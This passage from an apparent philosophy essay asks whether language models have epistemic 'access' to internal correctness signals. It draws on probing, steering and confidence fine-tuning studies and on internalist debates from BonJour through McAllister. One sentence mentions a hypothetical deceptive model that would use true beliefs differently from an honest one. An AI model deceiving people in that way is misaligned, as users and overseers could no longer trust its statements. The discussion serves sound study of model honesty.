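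Cacioli tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He describes these targets as coming from the model's own samples and not from an outside judge of correctness. But counting the right answers requires knowing the correct ones, so the targets contain outside information.

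The planned version failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy on the trivia questions dropping from 57.2% to 49.6%. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli had kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right. This left 1,107 questions, most of them with a confidence target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

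He then ran an unplanned version with all 2,000 questions, and the model separated right from wrong answers much better than before, raising AUROC to 0.774. A model trained on the same targets in shuffled order reached only 0.501, so the training format alone didn't produce the gain. However, the model trained on the unshuffled targets almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Both figures were too extreme, since it was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and on 77.1% of those it rated at 95%. Accuracy was again lower than before training, at 49.7%.

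On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is surprising for a model trained to rate its confidence on trivia. The fine-tuned model also wrote its answers in a different format, which may account for some of the gain. Cacioli treats the whole unplanned result as exploratory.

### What success in training leaves open

Successful fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to express information about its own reliability. The model may not have been able to use that information before training, because fine-tuning may have created the connection between its internal signals and what it says.

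Fine-tuning can improve a model's stated confidence whether or not the original model used the signal that a probe reads. Suppose the probe reads a quantity $w\cdot h$. If the later layers don't use $w\cdot h$, fine-tuning can adjust them until a high value makes "95" more likely and a low value makes "5" more likely. The trained model's stated confidence then reflects the signal, although the original model had no means of reporting it. If the later layers already used $w\cdot h$, fine-tuning may only have changed which number they attach to it.

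Researchers could tell the two apart by steering the model along $w$ before training it and checking whether its stated confidence changes. They could also train copies of the model to state an arbitrary property that a probe can read but the model has no use for. If the copies learned this as quickly as they learned to state their confidence, then success with confidence would not be evidence of access before training. The line-width experiment is stronger evidence of such access than any of the training results, because there the model reported the number in response to a question alone.

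## What epistemic internalists mean by access

In epistemology, questions about access arise from asking what makes a belief justified. A lucky guess and a well-supported belief may both be true, but only the second is justified. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) describe the relevant justification as the kind that, if strong enough, satisfies one of the conditions for knowledge. Internalists think this justification depends only on factors internal to the believer, while externalists think it can also depend on outside facts, such as how reliable the process behind the belief is.

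### Norman the clairvoyant

The best-known argument for tying justification to the believer's perspective is a case that Laurence BonJour published in 1985. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. According to simple reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, so Norman's belief is justified. BonJour thinks it is not. An observer who knew about Norman's power would see that the belief was no accident, but from Norman's perspective it is no different from a hunch.

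Some externalists reject this verdict. Sven Bernecker suggests that readers call the belief unjustified only because they don't think clairvoyance is ever reliable. Egeland (2020), in *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties*, replies that if this bias affects only judgments about clairvoyance, a similar case by Keith Lehrer still supports tying justification to the believer's perspective. In Lehrer's case, a surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know why he has them. Most philosophers who discuss the case think his beliefs aren't justified either. Egeland argues that if Bernecker means the bias affects judgments about every unfamiliar faculty, Bernecker needs an independent reason for that claim and gives none.

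Other externalists agree that Norman's belief is unjustified but explain why differently. Harmen Ghijsen argues that a properly working mind would have filtered out a belief with no recognisable source. Egeland answers with Norbert Jr., who lives at a time when clairvoyance is so common that people's minds no longer filter out such beliefs. Nobody has told him about clairvoyance, and Egeland thinks his first clairvoyant belief is as unjustified as Norman's. That is less obvious than in Norman's case, since young children also trust their eyes before they know that sight is reliable.

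BonJour's argument works only if Norman's belief simply appears, without any experience behind it. Bartholain (2023), in *Externalist Internalism*, points out that Norman's clairvoyance could instead work like sight, so that he directly perceives where the President is. He would then have a reason for his belief, and calling the belief unjustified would be much harder.

### Mentalism and accessibilism

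Feldman and Conee distinguish two views called internalism. Accessibilism is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer has a special kind of access to. Mentalism is the view that justification depends only on the believer's mental states. It implies that if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent.

Feldman and Conee defend mentalism with pairs of cases. In one, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby. Both read a forecast in yesterday's newspaper and believe on that basis that it is very warm today. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, which makes his belief better justified than Ray's. The weather is the same for both men, so the difference comes from Bob's experience. Feldman and Conee generalise from five such examples and acknowledge that this isn't a proof.

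Mentalism implies only that Norman is exactly as justified as a mental duplicate whose hunches are usually wrong. The conclusion that neither is justified requires a further claim, such as Feldman and Conee's view that justification depends entirely on the evidence a person has.

Neither mentalism nor accessibilism entails the other. Suppose a memory that someone can never recall still helps to justify one of their beliefs. Their justification then depends on something in their mind that they cannot access, which mentalism allows but accessibilism rules out.

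Gibbons (2006), in *Access Externalism*, uses an example to support the opposite combination, accessibilism without mentalism. He checks one evening that he has the ingredients for an omelette, and the next morning he expects to have cream cheese in it. In one version of the story, a note in plain sight on the refrigerator says that the cream cheese has run out, but he doesn't notice it. In another, there is cream cheese and no note. His inner life is the same in both, but Gibbons thinks his belief is justified only in the second, because in the first he should have known better. If so, justification depends on facts available to the believer, but not only on mental facts. Smithies, in *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, accepts both mentalism and accessibilism.

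In *The Evil Demon Inside*, Silins doubts that either view captures what internalists care about. He compares an ordinary person with a twin whom a demon deceives about the outside world. Everything seems the same to both, and internalists consider their beliefs equally justified. But many accessibilists claim only that anyone with justification for a belief also has justification to believe that they have that justification. An externalist could accept this claim, because it doesn't settle whether the deceived twin has any justification.

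### Actual and potential awareness

The most demanding form of accessibilism requires the believer to be aware of a belief's ground while holding the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* rejects this because most knowledge is stored in memory. Someone who learnt at school that Illinois was Abraham Lincoln's home state still knows it decades later, without being aware of where they learnt it or of the memory that preserves it.

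Most accessibilists require only that the believer could become aware of a belief's ground by reflection. Even this is too demanding if it covers every ground. In an emergency, a driver may form many justified beliefs at once from small visual cues that she could not later recall by reflection. A more plausible requirement is that reflection could reveal some essential part of the ground.

Stored beliefs also raise a problem for internalists who accept only conscious states as justification. Alvin Goldman objects that, at a given moment, nothing in a person's consciousness supports most of what they know. Feldman and Conee give two possible answers. One is that stored beliefs are justified only in a secondary sense, because the person has reasons for them in memory. The other is that stored states can themselves justify beliefs.

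Goldman replies that a disposition to have conscious evidence is not enough for justification. A train passenger who has just woken up could see the landscape by opening his eyes, but he isn't yet justified in believing anything about its details. Feldman and Conee agree, but distinguish evidence a person already has in memory from evidence they could acquire. Potential awareness therefore has to mean being able to become aware of a ground one already has.

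### Forgotten evidence

Forgotten evidence is harder for internalists to explain, because reflection can't recover it. In Goldman's 1999 example, Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but no longer remembers where she read it. Goldman considers her belief justified, and externalists can explain this by pointing to the source's reliability.

Feldman and Conee offer two internalist explanations. If only conscious states can justify beliefs, the vividness of Sally's recollection and her feeling of confidence might justify hers. If stored states count too, she probably has other evidence, such as what she knows about vegetables and the general accuracy of her memory. They doubt her belief would be justified if she had no such background evidence and no reason to trust her memory.

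Goldman then supposes that Sally got her belief from an unreliable tabloid and has forgotten that source too. He thinks that her belief is unjustified in this case. Feldman and Conee agree that she doesn't know that broccoli is healthy, but they consider the belief justified because she has lost her reason to doubt it. To support this, they imagine that she also believes that peas are healthy, which she read in the *Times*, and that she has forgotten both sources. They argue that it would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other.

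Gibbons, by contrast, thinks that forgotten information can make a belief unjustified. In another of his stories, he discovers in the evening that there is no cream cheese, forgets this overnight and expects cream cheese at breakfast out of habit. He judges this belief unjustified because he should have remembered. One could accept both verdicts by holding people responsible only for what they should still remember, which might include last night's discovery but not last year's tabloid. Justification would then depend partly on what the believer ought to remember, not only on what they can recall.

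### Ready access

The encyclopedia's definition of potential awareness doesn't limit how long a person can reflect. Bartholain proposes a stricter condition, ready access. A person has ready access to a fact if they are in a position to know it without significantly changing their epistemic situation, as research or long reflection would.

This fits the way people criticise each other's beliefs. Someone can justifiably believe that their bike is in the shed without having checked for a couple of days. But someone who believes they have lost the sunglasses sitting in their hair has missed something obvious, and their belief isn't justified. Ready access extends to facts outside the mind, such as whether a window in the room is open, and would also cover the note on Gibbons's refrigerator.

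The boundary of ready access is vague, and Bartholain expects that people will often have to draw it by judging whether a belief is justified. Ready access is therefore a poor test for disputed cases, though it is useful for describing clear ones. Philosophers who disagree about whether a belief is justified will probably also disagree about whether the believer has ready access to its ground.

### Awareness of a ground and of its support

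Someone can be aware of a ground for a belief without seeing that it supports the belief. In an example of Egeland's, Johnny remembers a trustworthy geography teacher telling him that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland. He has access to this memory, but from his perspective it has no bearing on whether Reykjavik is the capital. Egeland concludes that Johnny has no justification for the belief, and that accessibilists should require access both to the ground and to the fact that it supports the belief. William Alston defended a weaker view, which requires access to the ground but not to the facts that make it a good one.

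Feldman and Conee deny that having a justified belief requires any beliefs about justification. If a novice and an expert get the same good look at a woodpecker, only the expert is justified in believing that it is one, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like. This knowledge connects the experience to the belief, but it is about birds, not about justification. Feldman and Conee leave open whether a person needs separate evidence of the connection for very simple inferences, such as inferring one half of a conjunction from the whole.

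BonJour set a much higher standard in 1985. He required the believer to have a justified belief that the original belief has some feature, and another that beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. As Egeland points out, this seems to exclude young children and animals, who can't form such beliefs. The requirement also leads to a regress, because each further belief would need the same kind of justification.

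### Privileged access

Many accessibilists also require that a person's access be better than anyone else's. Bartholain calls this special access, a way of knowing that is both peculiar and privileged. It is peculiar if nobody else can know the fact in that way, and privileged if the beliefs it produces amount to knowledge more often than beliefs about other people's minds or one's surroundings do. People seem to have special access to how things appear to them, but not to whether a window is open.

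The main reason for requiring special access is the case of the deceived twin. The deceived twin has no ready access to an open window, because there is no window, but both twins have special access to the fact that a window seems to be open. If only such facts affect justification, the twins' beliefs are equally justified. Bartholain argues that the other motivations for accessibilism, including Norman's case, support only ready access. Someone who doesn't insist that the twins are equally justified therefore has little reason to require special access.

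Smithies uses "privileged access" for something else, a relation between a person and the facts about what they have justification to believe. If $Jp$ means that someone has justification to believe $p$, his principle is

$$Jp\leftrightarrow JJp$$

In words, a person has justification to believe $p$ if and only if they have justification to believe that they have it. His argument for the left-to-right half has four steps:

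1. Suppose that someone has justification to believe $p$ but no justification to believe that they have it.
2. They then have justification either to deny that they have it or to leave the question open.
3. So they have justification to believe "$p$, but I don't have justification to believe $p$", or "$p$, but it's an open question whether I have justification to believe $p$".
4. Believing either would be absurd, so nobody can have justification to do so, and the supposition is false.

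The third step assumes that a person with justification for each of two claims also has justification for both together. This is doubtful when the evidence is less than certain. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is 0.81, which may be too low to justify believing both together.

Smithies avoids BonJour's regress by distinguishing between having justification to believe something and holding a justified belief. After a history lecture, for example, a student may have justification to believe that Leif Erikson reached North America before any other European, whether or not they believe it. The principle concerns only having justification, so it doesn't require anyone to form an endless series of beliefs about their beliefs.

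This makes the requirement easier to meet but weakens what "access" means. Smithies accepts that a person may be too tired, too distracted or too dense to believe what they have justification to believe. Someone can therefore have access in his sense without being able to use it. Egeland defends a similar principle and says some of his colleagues find it too weak to capture the access internalists want.

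### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann argues that no awareness requirement can do what internalists want it to do. His argument, which Egeland sets out in full, has the following steps:

1. Internalists require the believer to be aware, actually or potentially, of something that contributes to the belief's justification.
2. This awareness is either strong or weak. In strong awareness, the believer thinks of the ground as relevant to the truth or justification of the belief. In weak awareness, the believer need not do so.
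3. If the requirement is strong awareness, it leads to a regress, and no belief is justified.
4. If it is weak awareness, the belief can still be an accident from the believer's perspective, and the requirement loses its main motivation.
5. Either way, we should not endorse internalism.

Suppose a woman sees a wet pavement and believes it has rained. Strong awareness requires her to think of the wet pavement as a sign of rain. If this thought must be justified, she needs a ground for it, and she must also think of that ground as relevant, and so on without end. If the thought needn't be justified, it is unclear how it helps, because it could be just another hunch. Weak awareness requires only that she notice the wet pavement, perhaps thinking of it as shiny. If she sees no connection with rain, she is in no better position than Norman.

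In reply to the fourth step, Jason Rogers and Jonathan Matheson propose that a seeming, a state in which a proposition strikes someone as true, can justify a belief. If it seems to the woman that it has rained, the truth of her belief isn't an accident from her perspective, even if she never thinks about the seeming. Bergmann answers with cases of people who have a seeming but can't think of it as relevant, and who hold the belief for some silly reason. Luca Moretti and Tommaso Piazza point out that such people don't base their beliefs on the seeming, so the cases don't show that beliefs based on seemings are accidental.

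Appealing to seemings may count too many beliefs as justified, however. Norman's belief could come with a strong impression that the President is in New York. If seemings justify beliefs, Norman would then be justified, although he would know nothing more about the source of his belief. Rogers and Matheson think that a belief that inexplicably pops into someone's head feels clearly different from one that seems true on consideration. That difference preserves BonJour's verdict that Norman is unjustified, but only if Norman has no impression that the President is in New York.

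Egeland argues that his own principle also avoids the dilemma. It produces an infinite series only of things a person has justification to believe, which he considers harmless. Someone with justification to believe $p$ also has justification to believe "$p$ or $q$", "$p$ or $r$" and so on, more claims than any finite mind could consider. But a person who never thinks about the ground of a belief may feel just as much in the dark, even with justification to do so.

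Mentalists can reject the first step, as Feldman and Conee do when they argue that having the right evidence is enough. This avoids the dilemma, but mentalists then can't explain Norman's case by his lack of awareness. They have to say that he lacks evidence, and then explain what makes a mental state part of someone's evidence.

### Causal internalism

In *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, McAllister suggests that a state can be accessible to the processes that form a person's beliefs even if the person doesn't reflect on it. For example, a driver who sees brake lights ahead brakes at once. Her visual experience is both the cause of her braking and her reason for it, though she doesn't consult a rule or think about the experience. McAllister thinks that people usually form beliefs in the same way.

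He calls a state directly accessible if it can be the most immediate cause of a rationally formed belief. The explanation of the belief must use everyday psychological terms and leave out anything irrelevant. Suppose a man believes his laundry is done because the dryer went off. The sound itself isn't the most immediate cause, because he wouldn't have formed the belief without hearing it. That he heard it on a Wednesday is irrelevant. He would also have formed the belief if he had only seemed to hear the dryer, so the directly accessible state is the experience of seeming to hear it.

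Causal internalism is the view that justification depends on all and only the believer's directly accessible mental states. It is a form of mentalism that excludes mental states that can't affect what a person believes. McAllister's argument for it starts from an idea he finds in Descartes and Locke, that careful thinkers can guarantee the justification of their settled beliefs even if a demon deceives them. Traditional internalists explained this by claiming that people can always know what mental states they are in. McAllister grants for the sake of argument that they can't, but argues that they don't need this knowledge if their habits of reasoning respond directly to the right states. *Internalism Without Luminosity* (Schoenfield, 2015) also argues that internal conditions matter because of their causal role, and that internalists needn't appeal to privileged access.

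Bergmann objects that this view may not be internalism, because it allows that people might be unable to become aware of anything that justifies most of their beliefs. His example is radio signals that directly cause beliefs. McAllister replies that signals which rewired the brain would bypass rational belief formation, and that any other signals would have to work through an experience. He argues that only conscious experiences and standing beliefs can be the most immediate causes of rationally formed beliefs. People are aware of these states, or could be, simply by having them.

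This reply rules out states that influence a belief only through unconscious processing, however reliably they do so. Such states cause the belief but are not reasons for it. Causal internalism therefore requires less reflection than accessibilism, but it requires more than causal influence.

### Rational relations between thoughts

In *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, Gertler (2015) argues that the focus on access is misplaced. In her view, the central question is whether external factors affect the rational relations between a person's first-order thoughts, meaning thoughts about the world rather than about other thoughts.

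In an example from Gottlob Frege, someone doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet, Venus. That person can believe that the morning star is visible and the evening star isn't, without being irrational. The external fact that the two are identical doesn't make the beliefs conflict from the person's point of view. We can explain this by how the two thoughts relate to each other, without asking whether the person can introspect either of them.

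Gertler's approach supports internalism, and she argues that it answers the charge that internalists overestimate how well people know their own minds. It leaves open some questions about what belongs to the believer's perspective. Rational relations between a person's thoughts can't include a state that isn't a thought, so one still has to decide which states count as thoughts.

### Blindsight and the feeling of knowing

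Two cases from psychology involve information that a person has but can't report directly. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When researchers ask them to guess what is there, such as whether a line is vertical or horizontal, some do far better than chance. The second case is the feeling of knowing, which people have when a word is on the tip of their tongue. Someone may feel sure that they know who wrote *Frankenstein*, for example, even though they can't recall the name.

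The views of access give different results for the visual information and for the missing name:

| Condition | Visual information in blindsight | Name that won't come to mind |
|---|---|---|
| The person is now aware of it | No | No |
| Reflection alone could make the person aware of it | No | Yes, if the name comes back with thought |
| The person has ready access to it | No | No, if recall takes a long search or a prompt |
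| It is one of the person's mental states | Disputed | Yes, if stored memories count |
| It can directly cause a rationally formed belief | No, if it works only through unconscious processing | Not while recall fails |

Suppose a woman with blindsight comes to believe that a line is vertical, with no idea why. For a simple reliabilist, her belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable enough. For an accessibilist, it is unjustified for the same reason as Norman's. If the visual information counts as a mental state, mentalists can allow it to affect justification, but mentalism doesn't require them to. For McAllister, the information is not a reason if it produces the belief without any experience. If it produces a conscious inclination towards "vertical", that inclination may be a reason, though not necessarily a good one.

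But if researchers tell her that her guesses are usually right, she can notice which answer she is inclined to give and infer that it is probably correct. This belief could be justified even by BonJour's demanding standard. Its grounds are her inclination and her record, both of which she can think about, rather than the visual information itself.

A person who has a feeling of knowing can easily justify the belief that they know the author's name, because they are aware of the feeling and may have learned from experience that it is usually a good sign that they do. Alvin Plantinga objected that if feelings of this kind counted as evidence, every belief would be justified, because believing something always involves feeling drawn to it. Feldman and Conee reply that many beliefs come with no such feeling, and that even when one is present, other evidence can outweigh it.

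The other belief is that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. If stored memories can justify beliefs, as Feldman and Conee allow, the person may be justified in believing this even while unable to recall her name. Causal internalism gives a less definite answer, because access then depends on what a state can cause. The memory can't produce a conscious judgment while recall fails, but it could as soon as someone mentioned Shelley. It is directly accessible if "can" includes what would happen with a prompt, but not if "can" is limited to the person's present situation.

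## Whether unreported information counts as access

Philosophers developed their accounts of access with people in mind. Anyone who applies them to a language model has to say how the model is related to the signal a probe reads, because "access" could mean several relations.

### Five relations to an internal signal

The table lists five relations a model could have to an internal correctness signal, along with the finding that best supports each one and the form of internalism it would satisfy.

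| Relation | Best supporting finding | Form of internalism |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can decode the signal | Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked candidate answers better than every output score they tried | None by itself |
| The signal affects the model's answers | Marks and Tegmark got models to treat false statements as true by shifting activations | Mentalism, if the signal is a mental state |
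| The signal affects stated confidence or the choice to abstain | Kumaran and colleagues moved Gemma's ratings up and down by steering | Mentalism on the same condition, and the causal part of causal internalism |
| The model can report the signal when asked | Gurnee and colleagues' model gave a line width that it had been tracking | Accessibilism that requires ready access or potential awareness |
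| The model treats the signal as a reason | No direct evidence | Causal internalism in full |

Whether information can be decoded depends on what an outsider can do. Reading a memory from someone's brain with a scanner helps to establish that the memory exists, but a mentalist would give the memory the same weight if nobody had invented scanners. Similarly, a probe result can show that a state exists in a model, but mentalists still have to decide whether that state is mental.

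In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) treat Marks and Tegmark's intervention as evidence that a model uses the information the probe detects. But the researchers supplied the statements in that experiment, so it doesn't show that a signal about the model's own answers affects which answers it gives.

For stated confidence, the best evidence comes from steering Gemma at the line break after its answer. Kumaran and colleagues checked that none of the answers contained words such as "maybe" or "probably", so the steering vector doesn't simply represent hedged language. But they built the vector only from correct answers, so the confidence signal it changes may not be the one that correctness probes detect. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that token probabilities track correctness, while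 stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. If so, a model ready to commit to a wrong answer could report that readiness accurately and still mislead anyone who took the figure as the probability that the answer was right.

A signal can affect a report without the report being about it. Tiredness may lower someone's stated confidence, but the stated confidence isn't a report of tiredness. In the line-width experiment, the model reported the quantity it had been tracking when researchers asked for it, but that quantity was a character count, not a sign of whether an answer was right. Song and colleagues would also require the report to be more reliable than a method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

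The last relation depends on the difference between reasons and causes. McAllister distinguishes conforming to a norm from complying with it. A driver conforms if she brakes whenever the lights ahead come on, but complies only if she brakes because they came on. A model that gives its wrong answers low confidence ratings conforms to the norm of being less sure when it is probably wrong, but it complies only if the internal signal is its reason for the low ratings.

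Background beliefs can change what a reason supports. In McAllister's laundry example, the man might know that his dryer goes off at random every day except Wednesday. The same sound then supports his belief only on Wednesdays. Researchers could similarly tell a model that its confidence has been unreliable on a certain kind of question, and then steer the signal. If steering moved the rating as much as before, the signal would look more like a mere cause than a reason. The experiments on Gemma leave this open.

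A model could have one of the later relations in the table without the earlier ones. The line-width experiment suggests that what a model can report may differ from what guides its behaviour. The driver is the opposite case, since she responds to a reason she may never report.

### Arguments for counting the signal

A mentalist can argue that unreported information may justify a belief without access to it. McAllister describes the usual form of mentalism as the view that justification depends on all and only non-factive mental states, which a person can be in whether or not the world is as they take it to be. Seeming to hear a dryer is non-factive, unlike knowing that it went off. An internal correctness signal can be high when the answer is wrong, so if the signal is a mental state, it is a non-factive one. The signal would then help determine what the model is justified in believing, even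 if the model never reported it.

McAllister objects that this view includes states that a person has no way of registering. He thinks internalism is basically the idea that justification depends on what believers can take into account when they form beliefs. A signal that a model's later layers did not use would not meet that condition. Feldman and Conee could reply that justification depends on the evidence a person has, and that a state which can't affect someone's thinking isn't evidence they have. But this reply again requires access, so mentalism no longer supports counting every signal that a probe can find.

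A second argument appeals to ready access, which Bartholain extends to whatever a person could know without much change to their situation. Rewording a question is a small change, so someone who answers better when the question is clearer presumably had the information all along. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting a chat model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence and improved its calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

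This improvement is weak evidence of access to a correctness signal, because lowering every confidence figure by the same amount could also improve the calibration of an overconfident model. Ranking right answers above wrong ones more reliably would be stronger evidence. P(True) provides some evidence of this kind, but hidden knowledge is what the probe detects beyond P(True) and the other output scores. An untried prompt might still elicit that knowledge, so these experiments can't rule out ready access. Success after fine-tuning on thousands of marked answers wouldn't count as ready access, though, because fine-tuning is closer to teaching the model than to asking it a clearer question.

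People also have evidence they don't mention. An expert who says "That's a woodpecker" rarely describes its markings, and nobody concludes that she lacks evidence. But she could describe them if someone asked, whereas a model's stated confidence is already an answer to the question of how sure it is. A closer comparison is with people who, like Reporter B, can tell their good guesses from their bad ones but attach the wrong numbers to them. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model was like this. GLM-4.5-Air was not, because its stated confidence did not reflect differences that the probe could detect. The comparison with people therefore supports attributing access to some models but not to others.

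### Arguments against counting it

One objection is that the access belongs to the researchers:

1. A probe can tell right answers from wrong ones because researchers fitted its weights to labelled answers.
2. The model has neither the labels nor the fitted weights.
3. So the ability to tell the answers apart belongs to the researchers and their probe, not to the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that reveals whether someone believes a claim, but the person in the scanner doesn't learn anything from the scan.

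The best reply is that the labels help the probe find the facts but don't supply them, as Gekhman and colleagues' control classifiers suggest. The second premise also supports the conclusion only if the model has no equivalent of the probe's weights. The model lacks those exact weights, but its later layers may have learned others that do the same job. Gemma's stored estimate suggests that something like this can happen, at least for confidence.

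The objection is stronger against views that require access both to a ground and to the fact that it supports the belief. A model could contain the signal while its later layers never used a high value as a sign of being right, much as Egeland's Johnny doesn't see the relevance of what he remembers. The researchers would know what the signal indicates because they had learned it from the labels. Alston's weaker requirement covers only the ground, so a model would need access to the signal but wouldn't need to know what it indicates.

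Another objection is that the signal may have no effect on the model. Probing alone can't settle this, because a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses a feature and, as Liu and colleagues add, an unsuccessful one doesn't show that the model ignores it. Steering shows that Gemma's stored confidence does affect the model. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction, though, so they didn't test whether the accuracy directions they found also affect it. If an accuracy signal had no effect, causal internalism would exclude it, since it couldn't directly cause a belief. A mentalist could include it only by showing that a state with no effect on the model's thinking is still a mental state.

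Critics can also point out that these experiments don't show that a model is aware of a correctness signal. Claude sometimes detected concepts that researchers had inserted into its activations, but that isn't the same as noticing that an answer is probably wrong. Many internalists would reply that a believer needn't be aware of a ground while relying on it. McAllister limits directly accessible states to conscious experiences and standing beliefs, but a standing belief can be outside awareness.

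Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that one can accept that a computer could have degrees of belief while denying that it has experiences. A lack of evidence for consciousness in language models therefore doesn't rule out standing beliefs. But an internal uncertainty signal has to be enough like a belief to count as one.

### Standards for a belief-like representation

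Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe depend on what people want. For example, an experimenter can offer someone a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, to see which claim they think is more likely. This test may not work on a model, which can't collect the money and might not want it.

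A representation is accurate only if it is mostly right about subjects on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is worth attributing beliefs to a model only if the truth of those beliefs helps explain the model's success. Correctness probes meet the accuracy standard fairly well, at least on the kind of question they were trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing claims that no model could have good grounds to accept or reject, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Conventional truth probes did badly on a similar test, often producing confident classifications for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's invented names.

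Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a model's success. Yet they accept that a model trained on misleading text could have false beliefs that were reasonable given its evidence. Many internalists think a false belief can be justified in such a case. The accuracy standard may help to identify beliefs, but it can't determine which of them are justified.

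The coherence standard requires beliefs to be roughly consistent and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. It also requires the method for measuring them to work on combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Probes that failed on negated sentences did not meet this standard. Correctness probes can also depend on wording, as when the probe gave very different scores to two right answers to the question about the Volvo B58. Coherence matters partly because a believer should have roughly one view of the world. If a model states 95% confidence in an answer but its internal signal corresponds to 40%, it seems to have two views, and it is unclear which one is its belief.

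Uniformity requires the same way of reading a representation to work across subjects. If a model used the same direction for truth on two subjects but with opposite meanings, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two different schemes. Orgad and colleagues were more lenient about reversed signals, and their probes still transferred poorly between many tasks. But uniformity is a practical requirement, which lets researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model with a more piecemeal way of tracking truth would still have beliefs in some sense. So a signal that works only for trivia could still be relevant to whether a trivia answer is justified.

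The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. In a hypothetical example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it recommends a newspaper instead. The change suggests that the model was using that representation in its recommendation. For a correctness signal, a similar test would lower the signal and check whether the model withdraws its answer or looks for more information. Patching Gemma's activations at the line break restored most of its ability to detect its errors, which is some evidence of this kind of use.

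Judging whether a model uses a belief appropriately also requires knowing its goals. True beliefs would be as useful to a deceptive model as to an honest one, but the two would produce different statements. There is still a stronger case for calling Gemma's stored estimate belief-like than for a direction that researchers know only from a probe, because the estimate affects the model's statements about its answers.

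### Whether language models have degrees of belief

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is 75% confident, they usually mean it literally, as a claim about the model's credence, or degree of belief. Researchers attribute confidence in all kinds of claims, not only claims about the next word, so they don't seem to be just describing token probabilities. Their stated aim of building honest models also doesn't fit the idea that they only want useful figures, whatever the model believes. Lin and colleagues, for example, recognised that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

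Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Degrees of belief might explain how a model can navigate and describe a simulated environment, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, which makes it more plausible that models have some kind of attitude towards claims, though not necessarily belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could predict truth equally well from those desires. Even a belief-like state might not be a credence, which links a claim to a degree of confidence.

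Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual measures would detect credences if models had them. Agreement among samples depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens also makes the answers agree more without changing the model. They suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full range of tokens, but say this still doesn't explain why the spread of answers should reflect credences.

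Token probabilities raise a different problem, because a credence is about a claim and a token is a piece of text. Keeling and Street consider several rules for getting from one to the other. The most developed adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no":

$$cr(X)=\frac{\sum_{t\in C_{\text{yes}}}p(t\mid s_X)}{\sum_{t\in C_{\text{yes}}}p(t\mid s_X)+\sum_{t\in C_{\text{no}}}p(t\mid s_X)}$$

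Here $s_X$ is a prompt that asks whether $X$ is true, and $C_{\text{yes}}$ and $C_{\text{no}}$ are the two groups of tokens. Suppose that a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, other words for yes 0.15, "No" 0.10, "probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. The probability of "Yes" alone is 0.55, all the words for yes total 0.70, and the formula gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. The formula leaves out "probably", although that word also expresses an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no clear way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Rewording the question can also change the result.

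Their argument against stated confidence is less convincing. They say that it can't directly indicate a credence because models generate words by random sampling. But sampling only adds noise, and a noisy report can still carry information. Greedy decoding also removes this randomness. They ask for a mechanism that would link credences to reports, but set aside methods that examine a model's internals. Gemma's stored estimate is now a candidate for part of such a mechanism because it links an internal state to the rating, although that state may be readiness to commit to an answer rather than a credence in it.

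### How confidence affects changes of mind

A person's degree of belief should affect how they respond to criticism. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues tested this on language models in *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They found that models become more confident when they can see their earlier answer, and give too much weight to advice that contradicts it. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025).

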